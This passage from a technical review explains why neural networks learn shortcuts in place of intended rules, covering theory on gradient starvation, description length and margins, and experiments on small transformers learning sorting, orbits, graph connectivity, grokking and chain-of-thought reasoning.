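Raising the third number's weight reduces the loss from the first step, because its average product with the label is 1 − 2λ, or 0.9 if 5% of examples are exceptions. The first and second numbers each have an average product of zero with the label, because neither predicts the label by itself. Their weights get a useful push only to the extent that a unit already happens to combine them in the right way. After that, both features grow by a similar percentage per step, but the constant push behind the shortcut is about √d times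 larger, ignoring logarithms, which is 100 times larger with 10,000 inputs.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide what follows into phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each unit has an outgoing weight whose sign stays fixed, and training gives the unit's weight on the third number the same sign.
- **Phase Ib** lasts for a number of steps proportional to log log d. The weights on the third number grow exponentially, until the network's answer matches that number on almost every input. It is then right on the majority and wrong on the minority.
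- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The shortcut keeps growing, but more slowly, and it now suppresses the XOR feature.

The shortcut suppresses learning of XOR partly because an example's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. The gradient is multiplied by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut has given the majority examples large margins, they hardly affect the weights, although they contain nearly all the evidence about XOR. Pezeshki and colleagues described this kind of effect in 2021 as gradient starvation, in which learning one feature removes the gradient for learning another.

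The other cause is the shape of the ReLU. XOR has no linear part, so a unit can help compute it only by switching on for some combinations of the first two numbers and off for others. When a unit's weight on the third number is large, that number determines whether the unit is on, and the first two rarely affect this.

By the main theorem, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d grows. This happens with roughly the amount of data that lets the same kind of network learn XOR when there is no shortcut, so the failure isn't just due to a shortage of examples.

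The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, which means the minority's share of the data tends to zero as d grows. It also covers only a limited length of training, so it doesn't show that the shortcut would survive indefinitely.

### How exceptions bring the intended rule back

If λ, the fraction of examples that are exceptions, stays constant instead, the shortcut's weight eventually stops growing. Majority examples increase it and minority examples decrease it, and the two effects balance when the margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), or about 2.2 if λ is 10%. But both groups increase the weight of the XOR feature, because XOR gives the right answer for both.

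LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealised version with a single unit, in which the XOR feature then grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

Suppose the shortcut is at its balance point and the XOR weight starts at 0.01. If we measure time in units of 1/η steps, where η is the step size, XOR overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units with 10% exceptions, 59 with 1%, and 404 with 0.1%. With no exceptions, R is zero and XOR never overtakes the shortcut.

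In their simulations of a real network with ten units and 100 inputs, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500 when λ was large enough. In a wider network, accuracy on the minority eventually reached 100%, with some units computing XOR while others still followed the shortcut. They call this evidence preliminary, and nobody has yet proved the result for a whole network.

Longer training may replace a rule that passes an ordinary held-out test if the rule still makes some mistakes on the training distribution. Those mistakes supply a gradient towards a better rule, though the gradient may be very weak. If the rule makes no mistakes there, more training of this kind creates no pressure to replace it.

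### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by counting examples rather than training steps. They start from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model is the one that lets us describe the data in the fewest bits. The description has two parts, which are the model itself and whatever extra information we need to recover the labels from its predictions. Leaving out a term that is the same for every model, an ideal learner with N examples picks the model p that minimises

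L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label needed when we use p instead of the true probabilities.

Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, but the shortcut loses 0.2 bits more per example. After 1,000 examples, the shortcut has lost only 200 bits more, so its total, description plus loss, is still smaller. The totals are equal at 5,000 examples, and beyond that the intended rule has the smaller total.

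If the intended rule is always right, a loss of 0.2 bits per example corresponds to a shortcut that is wrong about 3% of the time. A shortcut that is wrong 0.1% of the time has a loss of about 0.011 bits per example, which delays the switch to the intended rule until about 88,000 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, it has no loss, and the switch never happens no matter how much data we collect.

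More data can only help in the case described so far, but it can hurt if the input also contains a complicated cue that improves predictions in the training environments and fails elsewhere. Suppose that using this cue as well as the intended rule requires another 10,000 bits and saves 0.05 bits per example. The learner will start to use the cue beyond 200,000 examples. The intended rule alone is then the best choice only between 5,000 and 200,000 examples, and a dataset larger than that makes the system less robust.

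There may also be no range of dataset sizes in which the intended rule alone is best. If the extra cue took only 500 bits to describe and saved 0.2 bits per example, it would be worth adding to the intended rule from 2,500 examples, before the intended rule had overtaken the shortcut. The hospital cue in the pneumonia study was also worth adding, so more scans from the same two hospitals wouldn't have removed the advantage of using it.

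Marty and colleagues tested the account by training models to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They added two cues besides shape. The digit's colour was simple but unreliable, and a set of watermarks was predictive but took many examples to learn. Models switched from colour to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and from shape to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

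That agreement is impressive, but it comes from one artificial benchmark and depends on how description length was measured. The measure is the total excess loss a network accumulates before it learns a feature, when it is trained on data in which only that feature is informative. A "simple" rule is therefore one that the network learns from few examples. This makes the account useful for predicting how features compete from how quickly a network learns each one separately, but it doesn't explain why shape takes longer to learn than colour. The trained networks also switched between features gradually, mixing them for a while, whereas the formula predicts an abrupt switch.

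### Is margin maximisation the cause?

Gradient descent can also favour a shortcut when both rules are equally simple in form. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a task with 300 inputs. One is the label itself, another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and the rest are noise. A linear model could solve the task perfectly using the first input alone. The one they trained got all 1,000 training examples right, but its accuracy fell below 40% when they reversed the shortcut so that it agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, accuracy with the shortcut reversed was no better than chance.

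Gradient descent may favour the shortcut because of the loss function. Logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins even after the model classifies every example correctly. If a linear model can separate the classes, its weights converge in direction to the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

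Because the shortcut is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much margin as a weight of 1 on the true label. The smaller weight adds only 0.01 to the squared norm of the weights, instead of 1. The shortcut is wrong on a tenth of the examples, but the model can memorise those from their noise. Weights that match the noise in those examples raise their margins in proportion to d, the number of noise inputs, and change the margins of other examples only in proportion to √d.

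Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the true label if the shortcut is large enough, exceptions are few, and there are enough noise inputs for the model to memorise the exceptions. If the number of inputs stayed fixed while the dataset grew much larger, there would eventually be too few noise inputs to do this. The result is therefore compatible with the compression account, in which enough exceptions make the intended rule worth learning.

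Puli and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Hermann and colleagues, who found little bias in linear models, because the two tasks differ. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlapped, so no linear model could separate them. Training therefore settled on finite weights, and a model could cancel the amplification of a feature by giving that feature a smaller weight. In Puli and colleagues' task, the size of the weights matters because many different settings classify every training example correctly.

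Their remedy, margin control, uses loss functions that penalise overly large margins and so push all margins towards the same value. In their linear task with more examples than inputs, a model can give every example the same margin only by using the true label alone.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that this is only part of the explanation. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. It can be broken down into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. For linear networks on clustered data, they show that the patterns belonging to the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. If most examples share a shortcut, its pattern is therefore among the first the network learns.

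The advantage remains after training. When cluster centres are at right angles to each other, a network trained on squared error gives a cluster's pattern the weight

w = πm / (s + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average variance within clusters. If m and s are both 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.048, a ratio of more than six. If s is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance therefore matters much more when examples vary a lot within their clusters.

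Lim and colleagues prove that, as the penalty on margins becomes very strong, the solution approaches that of squared error. That solution can also favour shortcuts, so controlling the margin can't fully prevent shortcut learning.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Puli and colleagues' task, one input equals the label, so a linear model can fit every label with no error. Minimising squared error would also select the intended rule if there were more examples than inputs. Lim and colleagues' clusters are spread out, and no linear rule fits them exactly. Margin maximisation is enough to produce a shortcut, but shortcuts can also arise without it. Both proofs concern linear models, although each group found similar behaviour in small nonlinear networks.

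### Minibatch noise and the choice of optimiser

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem is about SGD, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reaches the opposite conclusion about minibatch noise. It models the training examples as players in a game. Each example mainly affects either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. In this model, gradient descent on the full dataset settles on the shortcut, while the randomness of minibatches lets training move to the core feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, smaller batches did reduce shortcut bias. Adding random noise to the images increased it.

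The theory makes the strong assumption that the network has already divided into separate core and shortcut parts early in training. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof doesn't refute it, because the proof requires batches so large that each gradient is close to the average over all possible data, which removes most of the noise in question. Whether small batches help in large networks remains open.

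The evidence is clearer that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can change which feature the network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a faster optimiser that has recently become popular for training language models. Muon rescales each update so that it has the same strength in every direction it contains. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all together at the same speed.

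In one experiment, researchers trained a small image network on handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel to each image at a position that depended on the digit. Both the shape and the pixel predicted every training label, so the data didn't favour either rule. On test images where the two disagreed, the network relied more on shape when trained with SGD and more on the pixel when trained with Muon. When the pixel was brighter in training, the network trained with Muon instead kept more of its accuracy on digits without the pixel.

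A preference for strong features therefore helps when the intended feature is the strong one. Dragutinović and colleagues give another example, in which a network had to apply the same mapping to seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. With SGD, the network found the shared rule and got the other pairings right, whereas with the simplified Muon it fitted the 14 pairings perfectly and failed on the rest. Removing simplicity bias sped up training but also removed what had led the network to the general solution.

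### What happens when the exceptions count for more?

If shortcuts win because exceptions are rare, giving the exceptions more weight in training should weaken the shortcuts. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) does this without requiring anyone to identify the shortcut first. It trains a model, collects the examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples.

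Puli and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and margin control. They divided each dataset into groups by label and shortcut, such as water birds on land, and reported results for the group with the lowest accuracy. The table shows their average accuracy over two runs, in per cent, and uses a margin penalty called spectral decoupling to represent margin control.

| Task (and shortcut) | Groups known when tuning? | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Margin penalty |
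|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | yes | 70.8 | 71.7 | 80.5 |
| Type of bird | no | 69.1 | 71.7 | 78.7 |
| Blond hair (gender) | yes | 72.8 | 75.2 | 81.4 |
| Blond hair (gender) | no | 57.5 | 53.3 | 70.3 |
| Toxic comment (mention of an identity) | yes | 60.1 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Toxic comment (mention of an identity) | no | 60.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |

When the researchers used the groups to choose settings and when to stop, extra weight raised worst-group accuracy by 1 to 10 points. Without that information, it lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The margin penalty helped in every row, which supports the view that large margins contribute to the problem, but it still left at least 18% of the worst group misclassified. Each figure comes from only two runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The baseline also depends on the training settings, since changing the learning rate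 and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shifted ordinary training's result on hair colour by more than 20 points.

The max-margin theory explains why giving some examples extra weight can help less than expected. If training continues until the model fits every example, the final direction is determined by the requirement that each example have a margin of at least 1, and multiplying an example's loss by ten doesn't change that requirement. Discarding majority examples changes the solution because it removes some of these requirements, but it also leaves the model with less data, which makes overfitting more likely. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory predicts that discarding majority examples will also slow the shortcut's early growth, because it raises λ.

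In some cases, though, balancing the data makes things worse. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest integer was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then counted the runs in which the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 examples where the shortcut failed.

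| Shortcut agrees with the label | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

As the usual account predicts, a stronger shortcut kept the smaller network from finding the intended rule. The larger network never found the rule when the shortcut was uninformative, but usually found it when the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

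Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger network learns the shortcut quickly, after which the majority examples produce almost no gradient. The exceptions then dominate training and reorganise the network. This is gradient starvation in reverse, since learning the shortcut removes the gradient that maintains it. In the larger network, gradients from the exceptions were about 17 times as large as those from the majority, compared with about 9 times in the smaller one. We would also expect a ratio of 9 in a network that has simply stalled, because the total gradient from 90% of the examples must then cancel the total from the other 10%. The measurements fit the explanation, but Chou and Hoang didn't intervene on the gradients to test it.

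They didn't test reweighting methods either, only data with different degrees of balance. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs of the larger network found the rule at 90% agreement, but 15 of those later lost it. A second layer doesn't always help, either. When the task was to find the remainder of the sum after division by 3, with the largest integer's remainder as the shortcut, a one-layer network did better than any with two layers.

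On balanced data, the largest integer gave no clue to the answer, so the network's failures to find the sum rule in 15,000 passes through the data were not shortcut learning. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using only integers below 11, the larger network found the rule in all ten runs on balanced data. Imbalance seems to help when the intended rule is too hard for the network to learn directly.

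## What do networks compute in place of the intended algorithm?

Nobody can write down the intended algorithm for recognising pneumonia, so researchers can show that a network falls short of it but can't compare the two step by step. They can make that comparison for sorting a list, because programmers have known correct sorting algorithms for decades. A program can also label any number of sorting examples without a mistake, so if a network learns something other than sorting, bad labels can't be the reason.

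Most of the networks in such experiments are transformers. A transformer represents each item of its input, called a token, as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step updates each list with information from the lists most relevant to it, and then a small fully connected network processes each list separately.

Almost all of the transformers described here are small models trained from scratch on a single task, so researchers can work out what they compute, but the findings may not carry over to large language models. The largest of these small models, which predicts planetary orbits, has 109 million parameters. Two of the studies, one on orbits and one on written-out reasoning, also tested large language models.

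### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The network read a list and then wrote it out in increasing order, one number at a time. Each time, it had to find the smallest number in the list that was larger than the one it had just written. One attention layer can do this, so the task did not need the second. Each network trained on fresh random lists for 60,000 steps, continuing well after it sorted them all correctly, until its loss was close to zero.

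Gatmiry and colleagues then disabled the attention step in the second layer of each trained network. Some networks still sorted every list, others failed on nearly all of them, and hardly any fell in between. All the networks had seen the same lists in the same order, so the difference came from their random starting weights. The researchers call the networks that still worked single-stage and those that failed two-stage.

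Both kinds of network perfectly sort random lists of 16 numbers, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't distinguish them. On lists longer than any seen in training, the single-stage networks fail, while the two-stage networks still sort almost perfectly, an ability called length generalisation.

The single-stage networks also can't sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 101 to 116, even at the length they trained on. If a list contains K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1), which is about 15 for 16 numbers drawn from 256. One gap in 16 is as small as 1, but the chance that all 15 gaps are that small is about one in 4 × 10²², and training used only about 250 million lists. Small gaps become normal as lists get longer. With 128 numbers, half of the gaps are 1, and in a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. Longer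 lists therefore consist largely of cases that were rare in training.

The attention patterns suggest why small gaps cause trouble. In a single-stage network, attention gives noticeable weight to 3.6 numbers on average, usually the correct next number and some slightly larger ones. Gatmiry and colleagues think later parts of the network pick the answer out of this blend. At eight times the training length, the blend contains 8.7 numbers.

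Most of the two-stage networks could still find the next number with the second attention step disabled when that number was only 1 away, but they needed the second step for larger gaps. The first step also seems to narrow the search for the second. When the researchers forced the first step to attend to a number larger than the current one, the second step usually chose a number between the two. On typical lists, the first step puts most weight on the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second does so about 99.5% of the time.

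In one set of 775 networks, another 40,000 training steps changed none from single-stage to two-stage or the reverse, although 16 networks stopped sorting correctly. We would expect a rule that makes almost no mistakes on the training distribution to persist through further training.

Changing the scale of the starting weights, by contrast, had a large effect. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26% of networks became two-stage. All 100 networks became two-stage when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. Larger starting weights produce larger early gradients, so the layer that has them probably learns first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything, training no longer pushes the second layer to become useful.

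### Is the simpler solution the better one?

In the sorting task, the solution that generalises is the more complicated one. This goes against a common defence of simplicity bias, that simple solutions are also the ones that work on new inputs.

Neither the single-stage nor the two-stage solution generalises better on every task. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks generalised better. The two-stage networks made mistakes when many values were close to the minimum, which is common in longer lists. With 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 4,096, the two smallest are about 240 apart on average, but in a list 16 times as long they are about 16 apart. The single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. On a third task, giving change by always taking the largest coin that fits, networks that relied more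 on the second layer tended to generalise better, though the pattern was weaker.

The deciding factors are which inputs a solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common when conditions change, and we can't determine either by counting layers.

The network's architecture also affects which solution it learns. The main experiments used one attention head per layer, so each layer could perform only one pattern of attention at a time. With two heads per layer, every network in the comparison was single-stage and handled longer lists. The failure on longer lists was therefore specific to sorting with a single head, whereas language models have many. Every network that represented tokens with 32 numbers became two-stage, and none did with 80, so which solution was "easy" also depended on the network's width.

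### Counting instead of keeping track

Some tasks seem to require one step after another. Suppose that a light is off, and each 1 in a list of 0s and 1s flips the switch while each 0 leaves it alone. The obvious way to find out whether the light is on is to go through the list and update the state at every item:

new state = δ(old state, next input)

Here δ is the rule for a single step. A transformer with a few layers can't perform 100 such updates in a row, because each layer processes all positions at once.

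*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows what a transformer can do instead. For the light switch, it can count the 1s and check whether the count is odd. A single layer is enough, because attention spread evenly over the list measures the proportion of 1s, and the fully connected part can turn the resulting count into "odd" or "even". Other step-by-step processes need a more general method. Each input is an instruction for changing the state, and a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one instruction is left. For 100 inputs, this takes seven rounds of merging instead of 100 steps.

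Liu and colleagues call all these methods shortcuts because they need few layers, but the methods are mathematically exact. They become faulty rules, the other meaning of "shortcut", only when a network learns them incompletely. Counting is easy to learn incompletely because nothing in an ordinary network makes its answer keep alternating between odd and even as the count grows. The network has to learn the right answer for each count separately, so training doesn't teach it the answer for counts that don't occur in the training data.

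In the experiments, each training list had 100 items that were equally likely to be 0 or 1, so lists had about 50 1s and hardly ever more than 75. For each of 19 processes, the best of 20 networks got more than 99% of states right on new lists from the same source. On the light-switch task, accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, and it fell further for unusual counts. It also dropped sharply on longer lists. Liu and colleagues inferred the counting method from these errors without examining the networks' internals, but the errors are what incomplete counting would produce. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a state at each step, made no mistakes on the same tests.

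The transformers could also learn the step-by-step method. When they were trained to write down each intermediate state and given a built-in bias toward recent tokens, their accuracy stayed perfect on longer lists and with different proportions of 1s.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The intended algorithm may be a scientific law rather than a procedure. Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths, while Newton explained those paths with a force that also acts on falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn something more like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force.

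Researchers trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A model that based its predictions on gravity should need few examples to learn this, but this model's force predictions for our solar system were poor.

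The researchers also gave the model forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so distance had no effect. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, which shows that the search worked.

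A similar test on the board game Othello suggests what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The first task had required only the legal moves, which can be the same on different boards.

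Transformers may still be able to find Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, so the model had to learn the geometry of space from examples. It learned the geometry only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't calculate gravity.

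The new study used exact coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors didn't build up. It also varied how many past positions the network could see. The researchers then measured how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity, using a simple linear formula:

| Past positions visible | Force on the planet (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
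|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees two positions can estimate the planet's velocity, but it needs the force to work out the next position. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The networks that saw more positions also predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

Here, training favored ellipse-fitting over the intended algorithm because it scored higher on the proxy. Liu and colleagues speculate that the ellipse-fitter would fail in situations unlike its training data, where Newton's law would still hold. Their readings are also indirect evidence. As with the hospital cue in X-rays, a network's predictions may not depend on the force even if the force can be read from its activity.

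### Training data that select the algorithm

Hiding most of an orbit's history is a crude way to influence what a network learns, and it made the predictions worse. Two other studies got networks to learn the general algorithm by changing the training examples.

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them. After training on random graphs with 20 nodes, the models were almost perfect on new random graphs. But they got almost no graph completely right if it consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups in which every node was linked to every other node in its group. Adding layers and searching for better settings didn't help.

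The intended algorithm uses matrix powers. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes, a 1 for each node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. The entry for nodes i and j in Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k links joins them. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, each layer multiplies three copies of its input, so one layer can detect paths of up to 3 links, two layers up to 9, and L layers up to 3ᴸ. They prove that L layers can't do better if the weights aren't negative. The longest path in a chain of ten nodes has 9 links, exactly the two-layer limit, so a two-layer network could in theory handle the two-chain graphs.

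The networks instead learned to treat two nodes as connected if both had many links. This often works in a sparse random graph, since well-linked nodes tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails on two separate groups of fully linked nodes, because nodes in different groups also have many links.

Ye and colleagues show that the hardest examples produce this behaviour. If two nodes are connected by a path of 12 links, a two-layer network can't find the path and can reduce the loss only by relying more on the link-counting rule. If most training graphs have paths short enough for the network, the rule mainly adds errors, and training weakens it. Removing the graphs with overlong paths led both the simplified and the standard transformers to learn the matrix algorithm. The removed graphs were all labelled correctly, but they were harmful because this particular network could fit them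 only with a shortcut.

The opposite remedy, adding variety, worked in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025). Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the task is to predict what follows the second trigger by copying what followed the first. For example, if T is the trigger, the sequence p q r T X s u v T should continue with X. A network that looks back for the earlier trigger and copies the token after it has an induction head, a mechanism that also occurs in language models.

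In every training sequence, the same number ℓ of irrelevant tokens came before the first trigger and between the two pairs. This meant that the answer was always exactly halfway along, at position 5 of 9 in the example, and a network could find it by position alone. The positional rule was never wrong in training. Even so, Kawata and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer learns the induction head if ℓ varies enough. Their measure of variety is

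R = max(q/ℓ) / Σ(q/ℓ)

where q is the share of sequences with a given ℓ, and a lower R means more variety. R is 1 if all sequences have the same ℓ, and about 0.14 if ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 19. The induction head wins when R is below a threshold, and the threshold shrinks in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens.

Varied sequence lengths favor searching for the trigger because the positional rule needs a separate entry for each length, such as "from position 9, look at position 5". Training strengthens each entry only on sequences of that length, while sequences of every length strengthen the trigger search. With more trigger tokens, the network must learn to search for each one separately, so the lengths have to vary more to compensate.

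In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a shortcut that makes no errors keeps its advantage however much data we collect. That is true if the shortcut's description stays equally short. Here, variety made the description longer, so a designer could defeat the shortcut without finding an example on which it failed. The proof covers a heavily simplified case, with one large gradient step for each of two sets of weights, but ordinary training produced a similar switch in experiments.

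Making training data more varied in one respect can make it less varied in another. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained their sorting networks on lists of 64 numbers instead of 16, even the single-stage networks could sort consecutive integers. But large gaps between numbers became rare in the training data, and the largest gap the networks could handle shrank.

### When longer training finds the general method

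Training for longer didn't fix the single-stage sorters, but it did fix the network that learned addition modulo 113. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this kind of delayed success and found that smaller datasets required more training to reach it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The algorithm it ended up with places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then calculates, for every possible answer c,

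cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 for the correct answer. With a single k, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds up the cosines for five values of k. Only the correct answer scores highly on all five. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other frequencies improved it slightly.

The network changes gradually, even though its accuracy rises suddenly. It first memorises the training pairs, then builds the circular method alongside the memorised answers while accuracy on new pairs stays low. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, then removes the memorised part, and accuracy on new pairs jumps. The jump didn't occur without such a penalty.

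*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives further evidence that the method is present early. It examines networks without attention that were trained on very noisy labels and got only 0.4% of answers right. When the researchers read the angles from the networks' weights and put them into a clean version of the algorithm, it got 95.8% right. The paper concludes that further training sharpens an algorithm that is already there. However, the researchers supplied a good deal of the clean version themselves, so its accuracy doesn't mean that the networks could nearly add.

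Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay favours the general method because it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising takes larger weights for every extra example, while the general method needs the same weights however many examples there are. The general method therefore needs smaller weights than memorising above some critical dataset size, although the network learns it more slowly.

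The theory also predicted, surprisingly, that a network that had learned the algorithm could return to memorising. Networks that had learned to add did so when Varma and colleagues trained them further on a dataset well below the critical size. Their accuracy on other pairs collapsed, even though all the examples in the dataset were correct and the networks already got them right. With a dataset near the critical size, the accuracy of some networks ended up in between, at 83% in one case.

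This helps to show how far more training can correct a wrong solution. Weight decay keeps changing a network after it reaches perfect training accuracy, so learning can continue. But weight decay favours small weights, whichever rule they implement. It worked against memorisation because memorising required larger weights with each added example. The single-stage sorting method has no such growing requirement, and Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that wide networks tend to learn it partly because it needs only small weights in them.

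The general method can also vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how different training settings led networks to add in another way, which researchers named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method described above. Some later work treats the two as versions of one algorithm.

### Can a network learn a rule it was never shown?

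The grokking networks trained on thousands of sums before they could solve the rest, so they may only have interpolated between similar examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) designed a test in which relying on similarity gives the wrong answer.

The task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Gray left one of the eight possible three-cell patterns out of the training loss. If the missing pattern is 111, the correct output is 1, but the most similar patterns (011, 101 and 110) all give 0. Gray proves that standard methods based on similarity must get the missing pattern wrong.

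The network could still learn about the missing pattern indirectly, because it had to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for that pattern therefore caused errors in other cells later. In 8 of 80 runs, a two-layer transformer learned the missing value within 50 passes through the data. With longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. On a related rule with more neighbours, all ten runs succeeded when the error signal could flow back through every step, and none did when the network predicted only one step.

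This disproves the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but it doesn't show that they can infer a rule without evidence. With one-step predictions, the data left the missing entry completely open. Gray fixed this by requiring two-step predictions, which determined the entry uniquely, and gradient descent could then often find it. The low success rate in the shorter runs shows that a rule can be hard to find even when it is the only correct one.

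### Writing out the steps

Modern language models do much of their reasoning in writing, which is called chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model with few layers can carry out a long calculation. Liu, Ash and colleagues had already used this to get transformers to track a light switch correctly. But a model trained on short calculations may go wrong on long ones.

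Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied chains of instructions such as a = −1, b = +a, c = −b, where the model must find each variable's value in turn. They prove that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to do this. A model trained on short chains can solve much longer ones if exactly one instruction leads from any given value to any other, as with turns of a dial, but if the instructions are arbitrary reorderings of several objects, it can solve chains only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

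The difference is how sharply attention picks out the relevant instruction. For five objects, 24 of the 120 reorderings move the object in position 2 to position 4. A model that attends to the wrong instruction can therefore get the right answer by chance, which probably weakens the training pressure to attend to the right one. Longer chains contain more such distractions. Huang and colleagues got around this by having the model solve chains twice as long as before, train on its own solutions, and repeat. They prove that this extends the length of chain the model can solve up to the maximum in their setting, and it also worked in their experiments.

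Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*. In theory, a transformer that writes out its steps can carry out any computation, but most of this power disappears if it must also generalise reliably to longer inputs, at least with a fixed set of tokens and standard position encodings. It can then solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Sorting and the light switch problem are in this class, but following long series of reorderings of five objects is thought not to be. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose models extended such series only by a fixed multiple before training on their own solutions.

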